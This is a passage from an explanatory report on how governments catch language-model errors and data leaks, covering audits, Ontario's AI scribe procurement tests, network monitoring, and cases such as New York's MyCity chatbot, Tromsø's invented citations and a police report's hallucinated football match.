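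Only two of the 22 bodies were municipalities, the districts of Kaunas and Kėdainiai. Staff in the country's other municipalities were very probably using language models by 2024 too, but the survey probably found only official projects and missed employees who used the models on their own through a browser. The audit covered strategy, rules and resources, so it does not show how often any of the systems gave a wrong answer.

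The audit office tracks what happens to its recommendations. Valstybės kontrolė's *Rekomendacijų stebėsenos ataskaita* (2026) reports that all seven were still open on September 9, 2026, sixteen months after the audit. The government had completed six of the 16 specific measures it had promised, and part of a seventh.

| Problem | Starting point in 2024 | Target | What had happened by September 2026 |
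|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies do not consider AI threats in their risk assessments | 4.5% do | 85% by 2030 | New method with a catalogue of AI threats; online course |
| No defined processes for managing AI data | 0% have them | 85% by 2030 | Rules due by the end of 2027 |
| Bodies avoid AI because they lack guidance | 47.9% | 15% by 2030 | Guidance due by the end of 2027 |
| No national overview of AI projects | No list | Public platform by the end of 2027 | Not finished |

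The national cybersecurity center finished its catalogue of threats, which includes errors by AI systems and leaks through models, almost three years early. About 4,000 people signed up for the first four training sessions in the summer of 2025. But five of the seven recommendations are not due until the end of 2030, more than five years after the auditors reported. A risk assessment method designed for the models of 2026 may be badly out of date by the time most agencies use it.

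The Lithuanian audit was part of a coordinated review of AI in the public sector, started by Israel's audit office with 11 participating countries, including France, Italy, Latvia and Switzerland. The review covers national strategy, funding, legal rules, information security and government projects, and the participants planned to publish the results in September 2025. Comparing countries on the same questions could show whether Lithuania's gaps are unusual. However, the topics again mostly concern whether governments are prepared, so a country could do well on all of them even if its chatbots gave bad advice.

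### Do the risk classes target the right uses?

There is a good case for the Act's approach. A wrong benefit decision can leave a family unable to pay rent, while a badly worded letter usually needs only a correction. Supervisors have limited time and could not make use of a database of every AI-drafted email in Europe. Too many duties could also discourage helpful uses. Nearly half of the Lithuanian bodies counted in the follow-up were already avoiding AI because they lacked guidance, and requiring a legal assessment for each summary would be unlikely to encourage them to use it.

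The Act's risk classes also fit past disasters fairly well. Michigan's MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits model would both have been classed as high-risk. The Act would have required someone to consider beforehand who could be hurt, to monitor the results and to tell people that a system was involved in their case.

The AI Act relies on a system having a known purpose. This works for a product that a company designs and markets for assessing benefits, but much less well for a general chatbot, whose purpose can change with each question. Bottom-up adoption makes this problem worse, because the person changing the purpose may be a caseworker who doesn't know of the Act, like most of the EU public workers whom Esnaashari and colleagues surveyed.

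Some failures also fall outside the high-risk class, even when everyone follows the rules. A website chatbot that misstates a general rule, a housing plan that cites invented studies, or an assistant that nobody uses would not normally require an incident report under the Act or a data breach notice. Each may do only modest harm, but a public chatbot can repeat its mistake to thousands of people.

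The Act seems right to reserve its heaviest duties for decisions about benefits, jobs and policing, but it relies on towns knowing when they are using a model for such decisions. They may not notice, for example, that staff have begun using a letter-writing tool to decide who receives income support. A town could reduce this risk cheaply by giving staff an approved chatbot and occasionally checking a sample of its logs for questions about individual claims. The logs would contain personal data about residents and employees, so the GDPR would limit who could read them and how long the town could keep them. Checking them would still be much easier than discovering the problem years later.

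## What do purchasing tests and network monitoring catch?

The Canadian province of Ontario gave its civil servants an approved chatbot and logged their visits to other AI sites. It also tested one type of AI product before doctors could buy it from an official list. The tests found errors in every product on the list, and the log showed heavy use of unapproved sites, but officials seem to have done little about either problem until auditors raised it. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers both checks and is one of the few government audits with evidence about wrong answers.

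### Ontario tests AI scribes

An AI scribe records a conversation between a patient and a doctor and turns it into a medical note. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, wanted a list of approved scribes for health-care providers to choose from. Vendors first declared that their systems met certain requirements, such as having security controls. Evaluators then scored the vendors on 51 requirements, only one of which tested whether the notes were accurate.

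For that test, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated conversations between patients and health professionals. The vendors ran them through their systems and sent back the notes, which medical professionals then checked. All 20 of the systems that Supply Ontario went on to approve had made mistakes:

- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
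- Nine invented information. Some notes included a blood test or a referral to therapy that nobody had mentioned, or reported "no masses found" when the recording contained nothing about masses.
- Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording, and six had this problem in both.

Two recordings can prove that a system makes mistakes, but not how often. If a scribe gets the drug wrong in one appointment out of ten, it has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of making no such error on either recording, and evaluators would need 29 recordings to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Since 12 of the 20 systems failed, the error was probably common. But all the vendors had the same recordings, so one unclear drug name could have caused many of the failures.

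### Why the errors barely affected the scores

Vendors could earn up to 530 points and needed 371 to get on the list. This is how the points were divided:

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls, except bias | 120 | 83 |
| Security | 93 | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
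| Note formats and related features | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 6 |
| **Total** | **530** | **405** |

Supply Ontario set no minimum for any single criterion. Security, accuracy and bias together were worth 123 points, so a vendor could score zero on all three and still reach 407, when it needed only 371. This is unlikely to have happened, because the vendor would have needed 91% of the remaining points, and the average approved vendor got about 82% of them. A vendor failing on accuracy alone is a more realistic worry. If the average approved vendor had lost all 12 of its accuracy points, it would still have made the list with 393.

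A presence in Ontario counted for almost eight times as much as accuracy. A vendor without one could score at most 371, so it would have needed full marks on everything else to pass. It is hard to see why a vendor's location should matter more than whether its product records the right drug, even though a province can reasonably want to support local companies.

Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's recommendation to give security, bias and accuracy more weight, arguing that the mandatory requirements in the first stage should count too. This argument is weak because vendors had only declared that they met those requirements, and nobody had checked. Supply Ontario did agree to set minimum scores for future AI purchases, which should help more than changing the weights because vendors couldn't make up for missing a minimum with points from other criteria. With weights alone, even if accuracy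 were worth 100 points, a vendor could still offset inaccurate notes with points for a large office in Toronto.

Approving these scribes was less clearly a mistake. Doctors' own notes contain errors too, and the evaluators did not compare them with the scribes' notes. If Supply Ontario had demanded flawless notes, none of the 20 scribes would have qualified, and providers could have bought scribes from outside the list, as they still can. The makers have probably improved their scribes since the test, but unless the test is repeated, a doctor choosing one today can't know which ones still get drugs wrong.

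Much therefore depends on doctors reading the notes. OntarioMD, a health body that advised on the purchase, issued guidelines telling them to, but the systems did not have to make doctors confirm that they had. A doctor who was in the room is well placed to spot a wrong drug, but spotting an omission is harder because the doctor has to remember what the note should contain. England's health service told hospitals in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as medical devices, which adds a check before the notes reach a doctor.

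### What the buyers took on trust

The vendors signed a statement that they had not edited their test notes, but nobody watched them produce the notes, so a vendor could have run a recording several times and sent in the best result. Supply Ontario has said it will consider live demonstrations in future.

Eleven of the 20 approved vendors also supplied no independent security audit or certificate, and five supplied no assessments of threats and privacy risks, although all of them declared that they had the necessary documents. Supply Ontario accepted their word on this and on keeping patient data in Canada. It asked vendors to describe how they guarded against bias but did not ask for test results. Such results matter because an AI scribe that recognizes some accents less accurately may make more mistakes in those patients' notes.

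The Auditor General of Ontario found a similar problem with a system that will use face matching to check the identity of people who register for online services. In 2022 the vendor reported that its test group of 214 people was too small. The ministry responsible did not challenge the vendor about this, and by November 2025 it had no plan for better testing. The system is not a language model, but any buyer could make the same mistake. The ministry says it has since tested the system with more varied users and given people other ways to prove who they are.

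In both purchases, someone identified the problem before the product entered general use. Medical evaluators saw the scribes' mistakes before the list opened in April 2025, and the auditor published them in May 2026. It is unknown whether an approved scribe harmed any patient in between.

### American agencies lose what they learn

Ontario at least kept its test results, so an auditor could find them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government. None of the four agencies required staff to record what they learned from buying AI, and staff did not do so systematically. The auditors chose the purchases for variety, so the sample doesn't show how common each problem is.

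The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a generative AI tool to help draft local communities' plans for limiting the damage from disasters, the kind of document a town might write with a chatbot. Awarding a new contract would have taken too long, so officials used an existing one that limited the conditions they could add, and they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the purchase. If the tool had invented a study about flooding, a local planner would have had to catch the error. FEMA had stopped using the tool by February 2026, but the reason is unclear.

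FEMA also used an AI system to find damaged buildings in aerial photographs. Its staff noticed that the system had trouble telling different types of homes apart, and expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document it, and FEMA kept the vendor for another 12 months. Colleagues who used the system under the same contract after a disaster elsewhere could easily have trusted it too much. FEMA has since retired this system as well.

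The Department of Veterans Affairs made a better decision about SoKat, a system that looked for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey answers. Someone with the power to stop the trial retired the system in January 2023, before full use, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. But nobody recorded the lessons, so the teams behind the department's several other AI purchases for suicide prevention may have to pay to learn them again.

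Excessive prices are the only problem that buyers seem to catch reliably. Army officials rejected AI targeting software for combat vehicles that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle each year, or more than $500 million for the fleet. Officials can see that a price is too high without technical training, but judging whether a model is accurate takes data scientists, and all the agencies reported trouble getting access to experts. Officials buying a system to help with veterans' benefit claims struggled even to decide how to compare the bids.

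Sometimes an agency has no requirements to test a tool against. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. GSA had never set out what the chatbot should do, so it had no agreed standard for deciding that the chatbot had failed.

Testing before a purchase also takes time. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that awarding a standard contract can take two years. If officials test a model at the start of that process, the vendor may have replaced it before the contract is awarded.

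GSA has a more promising approach for USAi, a platform that offers several companies' chatbots to federal agencies. GSA repeatedly runs the leading models through the same tests, partly to see whether new versions justify their higher prices. The White House budget office also advises agencies to use test data that vendors can't see and that resembles the data in actual use. To follow that advice in Ontario, the evaluators would have had to play new recordings to each scribe themselves.

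Small offices can run a simpler test. The Dutch municipality of Meierijstad's policy, published in the official municipal gazette (Gemeenteblad, 2025), requires that every AI tool be tested on at least one concrete task before anyone uses it. The test may not use personal data. A town could invent ten letters from residents and check a chatbot's replies against the rules, probably in an afternoon.

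All four American agencies agreed to start collecting lessons and sending them to a shared government library. Homeland Security planned to change its guidance by July 2026. The shared lessons should help other buyers avoid some problems, if staff are willing to record their own mistakes.

Purchasing tests can't catch problems with tools that never reach the purchasing office, either because the tools are free or because officials split the purchase to avoid a tender, as some did in Shenzhen. Network monitoring can detect some of these tools.

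### How logs and alerts work

When an employee opens a chatbot in a browser, the computer looks up the site's address and sets up an encrypted connection to it. Equipment on the office network can record which site the computer contacted, when, and how much data went in each direction. It normally can't read the messages, because they are encrypted between the browser and the chatbot company.

Software can raise a data-loss alert only if it can read the material unencrypted. It usually runs on the employee's computer or in the browser, though some offices send traffic through a gateway that decrypts it, inspects it and encrypts it again. The software then checks the material against a set of rules. A rule might match a marking such as "for official use only", a number in the format used on health cards, or text from a file the office has registered as confidential. When it finds a match,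 the software can warn the employee, notify the security team or block the upload.

Such rules are good at catching labels and numbers but bad at catching meaning. If a caseworker types a question about "the boy above the bakery whose mother is in prison", anyone from the town could work out who the boy is, but the sentence contains no name or number to match.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Here is an invented example. Staff send 240,000 messages to chatbots in a month, and 0.5% of them, or 1,200, contain personal data. The software catches 80% of those, which gives 960 correct alerts. It also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless messages:

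0.02 × 238,800 = 4,776 false alerts

The security team therefore receives 5,736 alerts, and only about one in six is real. That is more than 250 each working day, and a small team will soon stop reading them carefully. Stricter rules would cut the false alarms but miss more leaks. A city might do best to start with a few rules about its most sensitive files, such as child protection records.

### What Ontario's log recorded

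Between April and August 2025, 12,000 of the about 55,000 staff in Ontario's civil service visited roughly 400 AI-related websites. Microsoft Defender, a security product, logged the visits and rated each site's security from zero to ten. It gave 244 of the sites a score of five or lower, which the auditors treated as unsafe. About 15% of those sites were not work-related and had inappropriate content.

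The share of unsafe sites doesn't measure how much of the use went to the 244, and the audit gives no breakdown. Most of the use may have gone to a few well-known chatbots. A low rating also doesn't mean that anything leaked, since an employee may only have asked the site for a synonym. Pasting a family's case file into a chatbot may be a serious breach even if the chatbot is highly rated.

The low use of the approved tool is more worrying. Microsoft Copilot Chat, which keeps questions within the government's secure environment, had been available to all staff since October 2024, but it accounted for only 6% of their use of popular generative AI sites from April 22 to August 18, 2025. The other 94% went to sites without that protection. The ministry in charge was already tracking Copilot use, but nobody was responsible for acting on the logged data, and the ministry had set no target and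 did not meet regularly with senior officials to discuss why use was so low.

The ministry could not see whether staff had uploaded personal information, or stop them from doing so. But Defender recorded the size of what they sent. A large upload is more likely to be a document than a question, so the ministry could have picked out the largest ones and asked the staff who sent them what they contained. This would have been crude, but it would have needed no new software.

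Outside news prompted a quicker response. In February 2025, after reports of privacy and security problems at one AI site, Canada's federal government and British Columbia blocked it. Ontario warned its staff about the site that month and blocked it in March, without needing its own log to detect the problem.

The ministry reports that since the auditors finished their fieldwork in November 2025, it has blocked high-risk AI sites and taught more staff about Copilot, which it says now has about 23,000 users a month. The Auditor General of Ontario has not verified this and will check within two years. If the report is right, approved use has grown a lot, though staff may be using Copilot in addition to other chatbots rather than instead of them. By August 2025, before this extra teaching, only 3% of staff had taken the province's optional course on using AI responsibly.

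### Alerts in Washington and a search in Eindhoven

When the acting head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uploaded contracting documents to ChatGPT, software detected the uploads before any person did. Ontario's log lacked this kind of automatic detection. A junior colleague might have hesitated to report the most senior person in the agency.

There were several alerts, which suggests that the first one did not stop the rest, unless they all came at nearly the same time. A system set to block such files would have prevented the leak, but it would also sometimes block legitimate work, which is probably why many offices prefer warnings.

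The Dutch city of Eindhoven reviewed past activity and discovered that its staff had uploaded personal data to public AI tools. *Privacy and LLMs*, by Lintermans, summarizes the city's announcement. An analysis of the 30 days up to October 23, 2025, found many files with personal data about residents and employees, including youth care records, internal reports and CVs. Most of the files came from social services. Lintermans' company sells AI training, so the article has a commercial purpose, but Westhoeve, a lawyer, confirms the leak and attributes it to ignorance and convenience rather than malice.

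The city reported the leak to the Dutch data protection authority on the last day of that 30-day period. Once the analysis was done, it quickly blocked ChatGPT and similar sites, told staff to use only Copilot within the city's own environment, tightened its monitoring and asked OpenAI to delete the files. It is unclear whether OpenAI deleted all of them.

But staff may have been uploading files for months or years before September 2025. The city could not work out how much they had uploaded in that time or personally inform the people affected. The 30-day period ended on the day of the report, so the city may have had no usable records from before that period. If so, keeping logs for longer would have let the city measure more of the leak, and alerts like CISA's might have caught the first files within minutes.

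It is also not known what prompted the analysis. Eindhoven had more reason than most cities to look for leaks. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Reactie voortgangsrapportage geïntensiveerd toezicht* (2024), the regulator had placed the city under closer supervision in March 2023, and data leaks were one of five things it was tracking. It is unclear whether that supervision was still in force in October 2025. Other Dutch workplaces have had similar leaks. *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes a rise in breach reports involving chatbots.

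### What monitoring misses

Office monitoring doesn't cover employees' own phones on mobile data, which makes blocking hard to evaluate. After a city blocks ChatGPT, its log will show hardly any visits to the site, whether staff have stopped using it or moved to their phones. A better test would be to check whether use of the approved tool rises by about as much as logged ChatGPT use fell, and to survey staff anonymously.

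Logs can also miss AI features inside other software. In Ontario, a list of visited sites would not show whether staff were using Copilot, an approved chatbot, with data protection. Staff who opened it in Microsoft's browser were signed in automatically and had that protection, but those who opened it in Chrome or Firefox without signing in to their government account could lose it. The auditor recommended blocking Copilot in browsers other than Microsoft's, and the ministry is considering it.

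Meeting software can cause leaks that a list of websites probably would not explain. In September 2024, a former employee's unapproved AI transcription tool recorded patient information at an Ontario hospital meeting and automatically sent its notes to current and former staff. The province's privacy commissioner received a report in December. The audit does not identify who first noticed the leak, but it was most likely someone who unexpectedly received the notes. An office could prevent some such leaks without monitoring AI, by removing former employees from calendar invitations.

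The most important limit is that logs and alerts can't show whether an answer is true. They track data leaving the office, but a hallucination arrives in the model's answer, whether from an outside service or a local server. If a scribe recorded the wrong drug, the hospital's network traffic would look normal. The same is true if a chatbot invented a court case, as long as the employee's question contained nothing sensitive.

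Repeating a purchasing test after the purchase would catch more wrong answers. Supply Ontario could give the approved scribes new simulated recordings every few months and suspend any that keep getting drugs wrong. It already has medical evaluators who know how to mark the notes. Repeat tests would also catch faults that a vendor introduces in an update after the purchase.

### The cost to staff

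Detailed monitoring exposes employees' private matters as well as their mistakes. A log of visited sites may show that someone is looking for another job, and software that scans every message may reveal an illness or a complaint about a manager. Employees can't easily object, since they depend on the office for their income.

Meierijstad's policy in the Gemeenteblad calls for AI tools to record who uses them, when and how, and for the staff handbook to explain how the city logs and monitors its employees. Telling employees about monitoring seems like the minimum, and it might also prevent leaks by making them think before they paste information into a tool. But it could lead to more leaks if employees switch to using AI on their phones.

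People outside the security team may also see the records. Hartholt (2026) explains in *Ook ChatGPT-gesprekken van ambtenaren kunnen openbaar worden via Woo* that the conversations Dutch officials have with ChatGPT or Copilot while preparing policy can become public, and that deleting them can have legal consequences. Existing law mostly covers these conversations, but government bodies still lack practical guidance. Publishing them could help outsiders trace a bad policy to a chatbot's bad answer, but it could also discourage officials from asking the naive questions that would have improved the policy.

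An office can limit the intrusion by doing the least revealing checks first. Ontario could have learned that its approved chatbot was unpopular from counts of visits by department, without names. Reading content is easier to justify when a rule has flagged a sensitive file, and the office can restrict who sees the flagged content and how soon they must delete it. Doing no monitoring would protect employees' privacy but leave residents' information less protected. Residents have even less control over what happens to their information, as when families in Eindhoven had their youth care files put into a chatbot without choosing it.

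## What have journalists, courts and other outsiders caught?

Logs and alerts miss some wrong answers, so people have to catch them. Outsiders who knew the subject, such as reporters, university lecturers and opposing lawyers, drew attention to most of the known cases in which a government gave out false information from a language model. Outsiders can't fix the errors they find, so correction depends on whether officials act.

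### New York's MyCity chatbot

The best documented case of a government chatbot misinforming the public is the one New York City launched in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. Unlike Kingsland's private ChatGPT account, it was an official project, which Mayor Eric Adams announced himself.

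On March 29, 2024, The Markup, a newsroom that covers technology, published the results of asking the chatbot the kinds of questions a small business owner might have. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It’s Encouraging Illegal Behavior* (2024), a follow-up four days later, repeats some of them:

| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
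| Must landlords accept tenants who pay with rental assistance? | No | Yes, with rare exceptions |
| May a business take its workers' tips? | Yes | No |
| May a business refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law from 2020 |

Quartz points out that the city had banned discrimination against tenants on rental assistance in 2008, so the chatbot's error was not due to a recent change in the law. A landlord who followed the city chatbot's advice would have broken a law the city itself enforces.

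The reporters typed in questions and compared the answers with the rules, which took no special access to the system. A city lawyer could have done the same before the launch. At a panel that same month, the city's commissioner for small business services had said "That can't happen to government" about an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds led to a lawsuit.

Adams kept the chatbot online. On April 2 he said his staff had the story and would fix the problems, and one of his advisers compared the errors to those of early online maps. The page had warned that the chatbot might "occasionally" produce incorrect content. The city changed the warning to call the chatbot a beta product and tell visitors not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes.

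Adams had a point that such systems improve, and some of the chatbot's answers did. The warning was a weaker defense, because a business owner who could check every answer against the city's rules would have had little need for the chatbot.

The wrong answers were also hard to reproduce. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if a landlord failed to make repairs, and the chatbot answered no. Reporters then asked the question twice in the same words, and both answers were very different from the one the lawyer got. An official who tried the question once could easily have concluded that the problem had been fixed.

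#### The comptroller's test

In March 2025, a year after the first report, the city expanded the chatbot to cover general city services as well as business rules. On December 30, 2025, the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected auditor, published the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System*. Most of the audit concerns the wider MyCity website, on which the city had spent more than $100 million, but the auditors also tested the chatbot.

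When asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from its property line, the chatbot replied that it had no information. When asked again in the same words, it gave a detailed answer. It gave no useful answer about summer programs "for kid 5 year old", but a detailed one about programs "for 5 year old kid". People who speak English as a second language were therefore likely to get worse service.

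The Markup found confident false answers in 2024, while the auditors mostly describe refusals and inconsistency. The city seems to have limited which questions the chatbot would answer. Refusals are safer than false answers because people who get no answer can look elsewhere. But a chatbot for businesses isn't much use to a restaurant if it sometimes refuses to discuss trash collection.

The technology office and the auditors disagreed about how bad the chatbot was. The office said that about 2.25% of responses drew negative feedback, while the auditors put the figure at 71%. Both percentages seem to rest on much the same clicks. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions, and 70 people rated an answer, 50 of them negatively. Those 50 negative ratings are 71% of all ratings but only about 2.3% of 2,200 questions. Neither figure is an error rate, because the office assumed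 that everyone who didn't click was satisfied, and the auditors counted only people who clicked, who were probably unhappier than the average user.

The office also claimed an accuracy of over 95%. The auditors calculated accuracy as a share of all questions users had asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August. If those rates held for both months, between 160 and 330 questions went without an accurate answer. These figures still rely on the office's own judgment of which answers were right, which the auditors doubted because the office's August report recorded no inconsistent responses.

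The office rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations, including one for structured tests designed to provoke wrong answers. It replied that it already ran such tests, and as evidence it supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The summary was too vague to show whether anyone had looked for wrong answers.

#### Why the city finally closed it

Zohran Mamdani became mayor of New York City in January 2026 and had to close a $12 billion budget gap. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, a member of his transition team had seen the newsroom's reporting and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars, or about 0.004% of the gap. The city had taken it down by February 4, 2026.

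The errors became public about five months after the launch, and the city removed the chatbot about 22 months later. (The comptroller dates the launch to September 2023, which would make the first gap about six months.) The mayor's spokesperson credited the reporting and did not mention the audit, although the comptroller had published it only five weeks earlier. The change of mayor probably mattered most. Adams had promised the best chatbot on the globe, so closing it would have embarrassed him, whereas Mamdani could present it as his predecessor's waste.

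Removing the chatbot didn't help anyone who had already followed its advice. It isn't known whether any landlord turned away a tenant because of that advice.

In January 2024, Austria's public employment service, AMS, launched a careers chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Within days, users found gender bias simply by describing similar people of different sexes. The chatbot steered men toward IT and women toward hospitality or gender studies. AMS's first response was to defend the chatbot and promise to improve it, not to withdraw it.

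### Tromsø's invented research

Needing to save money, the northern Norwegian city of Tromsø published a plan on February 18, 2025, to close eight schools. A background document summarized research on school size. Lecturers who train teachers at the local university were preparing a formal response to the plan and couldn't find several of the studies it cited. They told the press, and the local newspaper iTromsø broke the story on March 27, 37 days after the plan came out.

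The accounting firm PwC investigated for the city, and its *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025) explains how the references got in. Staff had written a text about school sizes, which they asked ChatGPT to summarize. They then asked it for sources, and seven of those it supplied did not exist. Asking for sources after writing the text is likely to produce hallucinations, because the model has to find support for claims that may never have had any.

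Staff on the project mostly used private ChatGPT accounts. In an AI policy adopted in September 2024, the city told employees to check what a model wrote, but it had given them no training. PwC could not establish whether the policy was already in force when staff used ChatGPT for the research chapter.

*Skolen min* (Giske, Skog and colleagues, 2026), the newspaper's account of its own methods, describes how reporters confirmed the lecturers' suspicion. They searched university archives, a library catalogue and the national register of research publications. They also phoned researchers cited in the document, who said that the references and quotations were not real. AI-text detectors helped less. One flagged nine of the 18 references, and the newspaper's own detector could show only that passages resembled AI-written text.

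The city listened to the lecturers, but they were probably not the first to notice the problem. PwC found that someone had left a comment in the working document asking whether AI had generated the sources. Nobody followed it up, since no single person was responsible for checking the text. iTromsø later reported that someone had warned of errors in the sources two months before publication. If that is right, the failure was detected more than three months before the city acted. The managers who might have caught it received the document on a Friday, and staff presented it the following Monday.

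Tromsø acted faster than New York once the story was out. It stopped the consultation and withdrew the plan, and its director of education resigned, as Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø* reports. The city's chief executive also left that autumn, though by then there were other complaints against him. Officials in Tromsø had less room to argue than Adams did. They could hardly defend citing a book that didn't exist by promising improvement over time, and parents who stood to lose their local school had good reason to keep up the pressure.

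#### The fight over the chat logs

It is less clear how much ChatGPT shaped the plan itself. PwC concluded in June 2025 that the invented sources had not affected the proposal, because the council had already decided in 2021 to have fewer and larger schools. The 2021 decision plausibly explains the plan's general direction, but not why the city chose those eight schools.

iTromsø and two other newsrooms asked for the project's ChatGPT logs. The city refused, changed its reasons several times, and argued that the logs were not documents. The newspaper then discovered that the city had given them to PwC. It appealed to the county governor, a state official who hears such complaints, and the governor ruled that Norway's freedom of information law covers chat logs.

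The city handed over several hundred pages, and iTromsø published its findings in September, six months after its first story. According to Giske and colleagues, the logs show the project leader telling ChatGPT not to check the text and sources. In a headline that month, the newspaper reported that someone had also asked ChatGPT which schools could close. The newspaper concludes that ChatGPT wrote the whole report, a much stronger claim than PwC made. Both had a stake in their accounts, since the newspaper was entering its work for a journalism prize and PwC was working for the city. PwC also did not independently verify what it was told.

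Reporters also found that the city had broken the tender rules when it hired a consultant for the school plan. This led them to nearly 300 other contracts, worth over 200 million kroner, that may have been illegal too.

### A football match that never happened

In October 2025 a safety group led by Birmingham City Council decided to ban fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, and the force's written case cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham on November 9, 2023.

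On December 1, Lord Mann, the British government's independent adviser on antisemitism, told a parliamentary committee that the two clubs had never played each other. West Ham had beaten the Greek club Olympiacos on the day of the supposed match, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Mann was unusually well placed to spot errors in the police account because he chairs a Leeds supporters' group and had gone to Amsterdam to study the disorder around an earlier Maccabi match there.

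The committee had more trouble finding out where the match came from. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told members on December 1 that it came from "social media scraping" and denied that AI was involved. On January 6 he said that the force did not use AI and that someone had found the match through Google. Six days later he wrote to acknowledge that it had come from Microsoft's Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) sets out this sequence. The committee accepts that Guildford had not been told about Copilot, but notes that others in the force knew by January 6. Evidence from the force suggests that the use of Copilot was unauthorized.

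It therefore took 38 days for someone to expose the false match in public and 80 for the force to admit that AI had produced it. The force admitted this only after the government had ordered an inspection. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of police, interviewed 20 people, one of whom told his team that the match was "an AI hallucination" (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*).

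The false match first appeared in a report for a meeting on October 24, eight days after the decision to ban the fans, so it did not cause the ban. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026) gives the impression that it did. Copilot may still have contributed to the decision. The committee found that a police letter of October 10 contained questionable claims about the disorder in Amsterdam, and that some of these also came from an AI search.

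The force's other errors were more serious than the invented match. Police told the safety group that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that the only person thrown into the water was a Maccabi fan. Cooke blames the overall picture on confirmation bias, meaning that officers too readily accepted whatever fitted their view of the fans. A language model is risky for someone with that bias because it can supply a convenient claim in seconds. The invented match was the easiest error to prove, though, and proving it led investigators to discover the use of Copilot.

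The safety group could have caught some of this. Its chair had to ask the police for a clearer rationale between meetings, and the committee criticized the group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence. *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban on Israeli football fans* (Harris, 2026) reports that the affair forced Guildford out. The criticism and his departure came after the match on November 6, too late to help the Maccabi fans.

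### A contractor's report in Australia

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department on an automated system that penalizes job seekers who miss appointments or other obligations. The department paid about A$440,000 for the report and published it the same year. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book that did not exist. The supposed author was a colleague whose work he knew, and the title was outside her field.

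Rudge told the press, and the *Australian Financial Review* reported on the errors in August. In October the department published a corrected version, which dropped an invented quotation from a court judgment and disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. Deloitte agreed to refund the last installment of its fee. The department maintained that the report's findings and recommendations still stood.

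In this case the model's output reached government through a contractor, and an agency may have no trace of such use. The department had bought the report through a normal contract and could have read it before publishing it. Looking up each reference would have cost very little compared with the fee. Rudge found the problem because he happened to know the literature, and a report on a more obscure subject might never have had a reader who did.

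### What comes out in court

Lawsuits can expose the use of a language model even when they are about something else. In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, published an opinion on immigration agents' use of force against protesters and journalists. In a footnote, she described body camera footage of an agent asking ChatGPT to compile a narrative for a report from a short sentence about an encounter and several images. Ellis wrote that this use of ChatGPT undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports did not match the video.

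A reporter would have struggled to find this, because the finished report would have looked like any other and police video is often hard to obtain. Because of the lawsuit, a judge had the video and was already comparing it with what the agents had written.

Opposing lawyers have an even stronger reason to look for errors. In Nevada County, California, defense lawyers with a client who might go to jail found faulty citations in several of the district attorney's filings in 2025. The district attorney, who ran a small office and had no software vendor to blame, acknowledged that a prosecutor had used AI to prepare one of the filings and said the office had withdrawn it.

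A court can also disclose its own use of a language model. In a 2024 Dutch dispute between neighbors over solar panels, a judge in the province of Gelderland wrote in the ruling that ChatGPT had helped estimate how long such panels last. Lawyers criticized the judge for relying on ChatGPT, but the disclosure let the losing side see where the estimate came from and gave them the chance to challenge it on appeal.

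An opposing lawyer never sees most of what a town writes with a language model. Courts are good at catching errors in formal, high-stakes decisions where both sides see the documents. They are poorly suited to catching a chatbot that gives a café owner the wrong rule about cash, because the owner is unlikely to sue and may not find out until an inspector comes.

### Reading officials' chats in Washington State

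Reporters can also look for language model use without starting from a particular failure. In 2025 Nate Sanford, a reporter for the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX, asked cities in Washington State for their officials' ChatGPT histories. Everett and Bellingham were among the cities that supplied them. The histories run to thousands of pages and show officials using ChatGPT to draft policy documents and answers to auditors.

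A reporter with a chat history can compare the model's draft with what the city published and see how much the official changed. Errors are harder to find, because someone has to check whether the published text is true, and with thousands of pages, a newsroom can do this for only a few documents. Residents learned a good deal from the Washington reporting about how their officials worked, but it can't show how often those officials got something wrong because of ChatGPT.

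### What outsiders need

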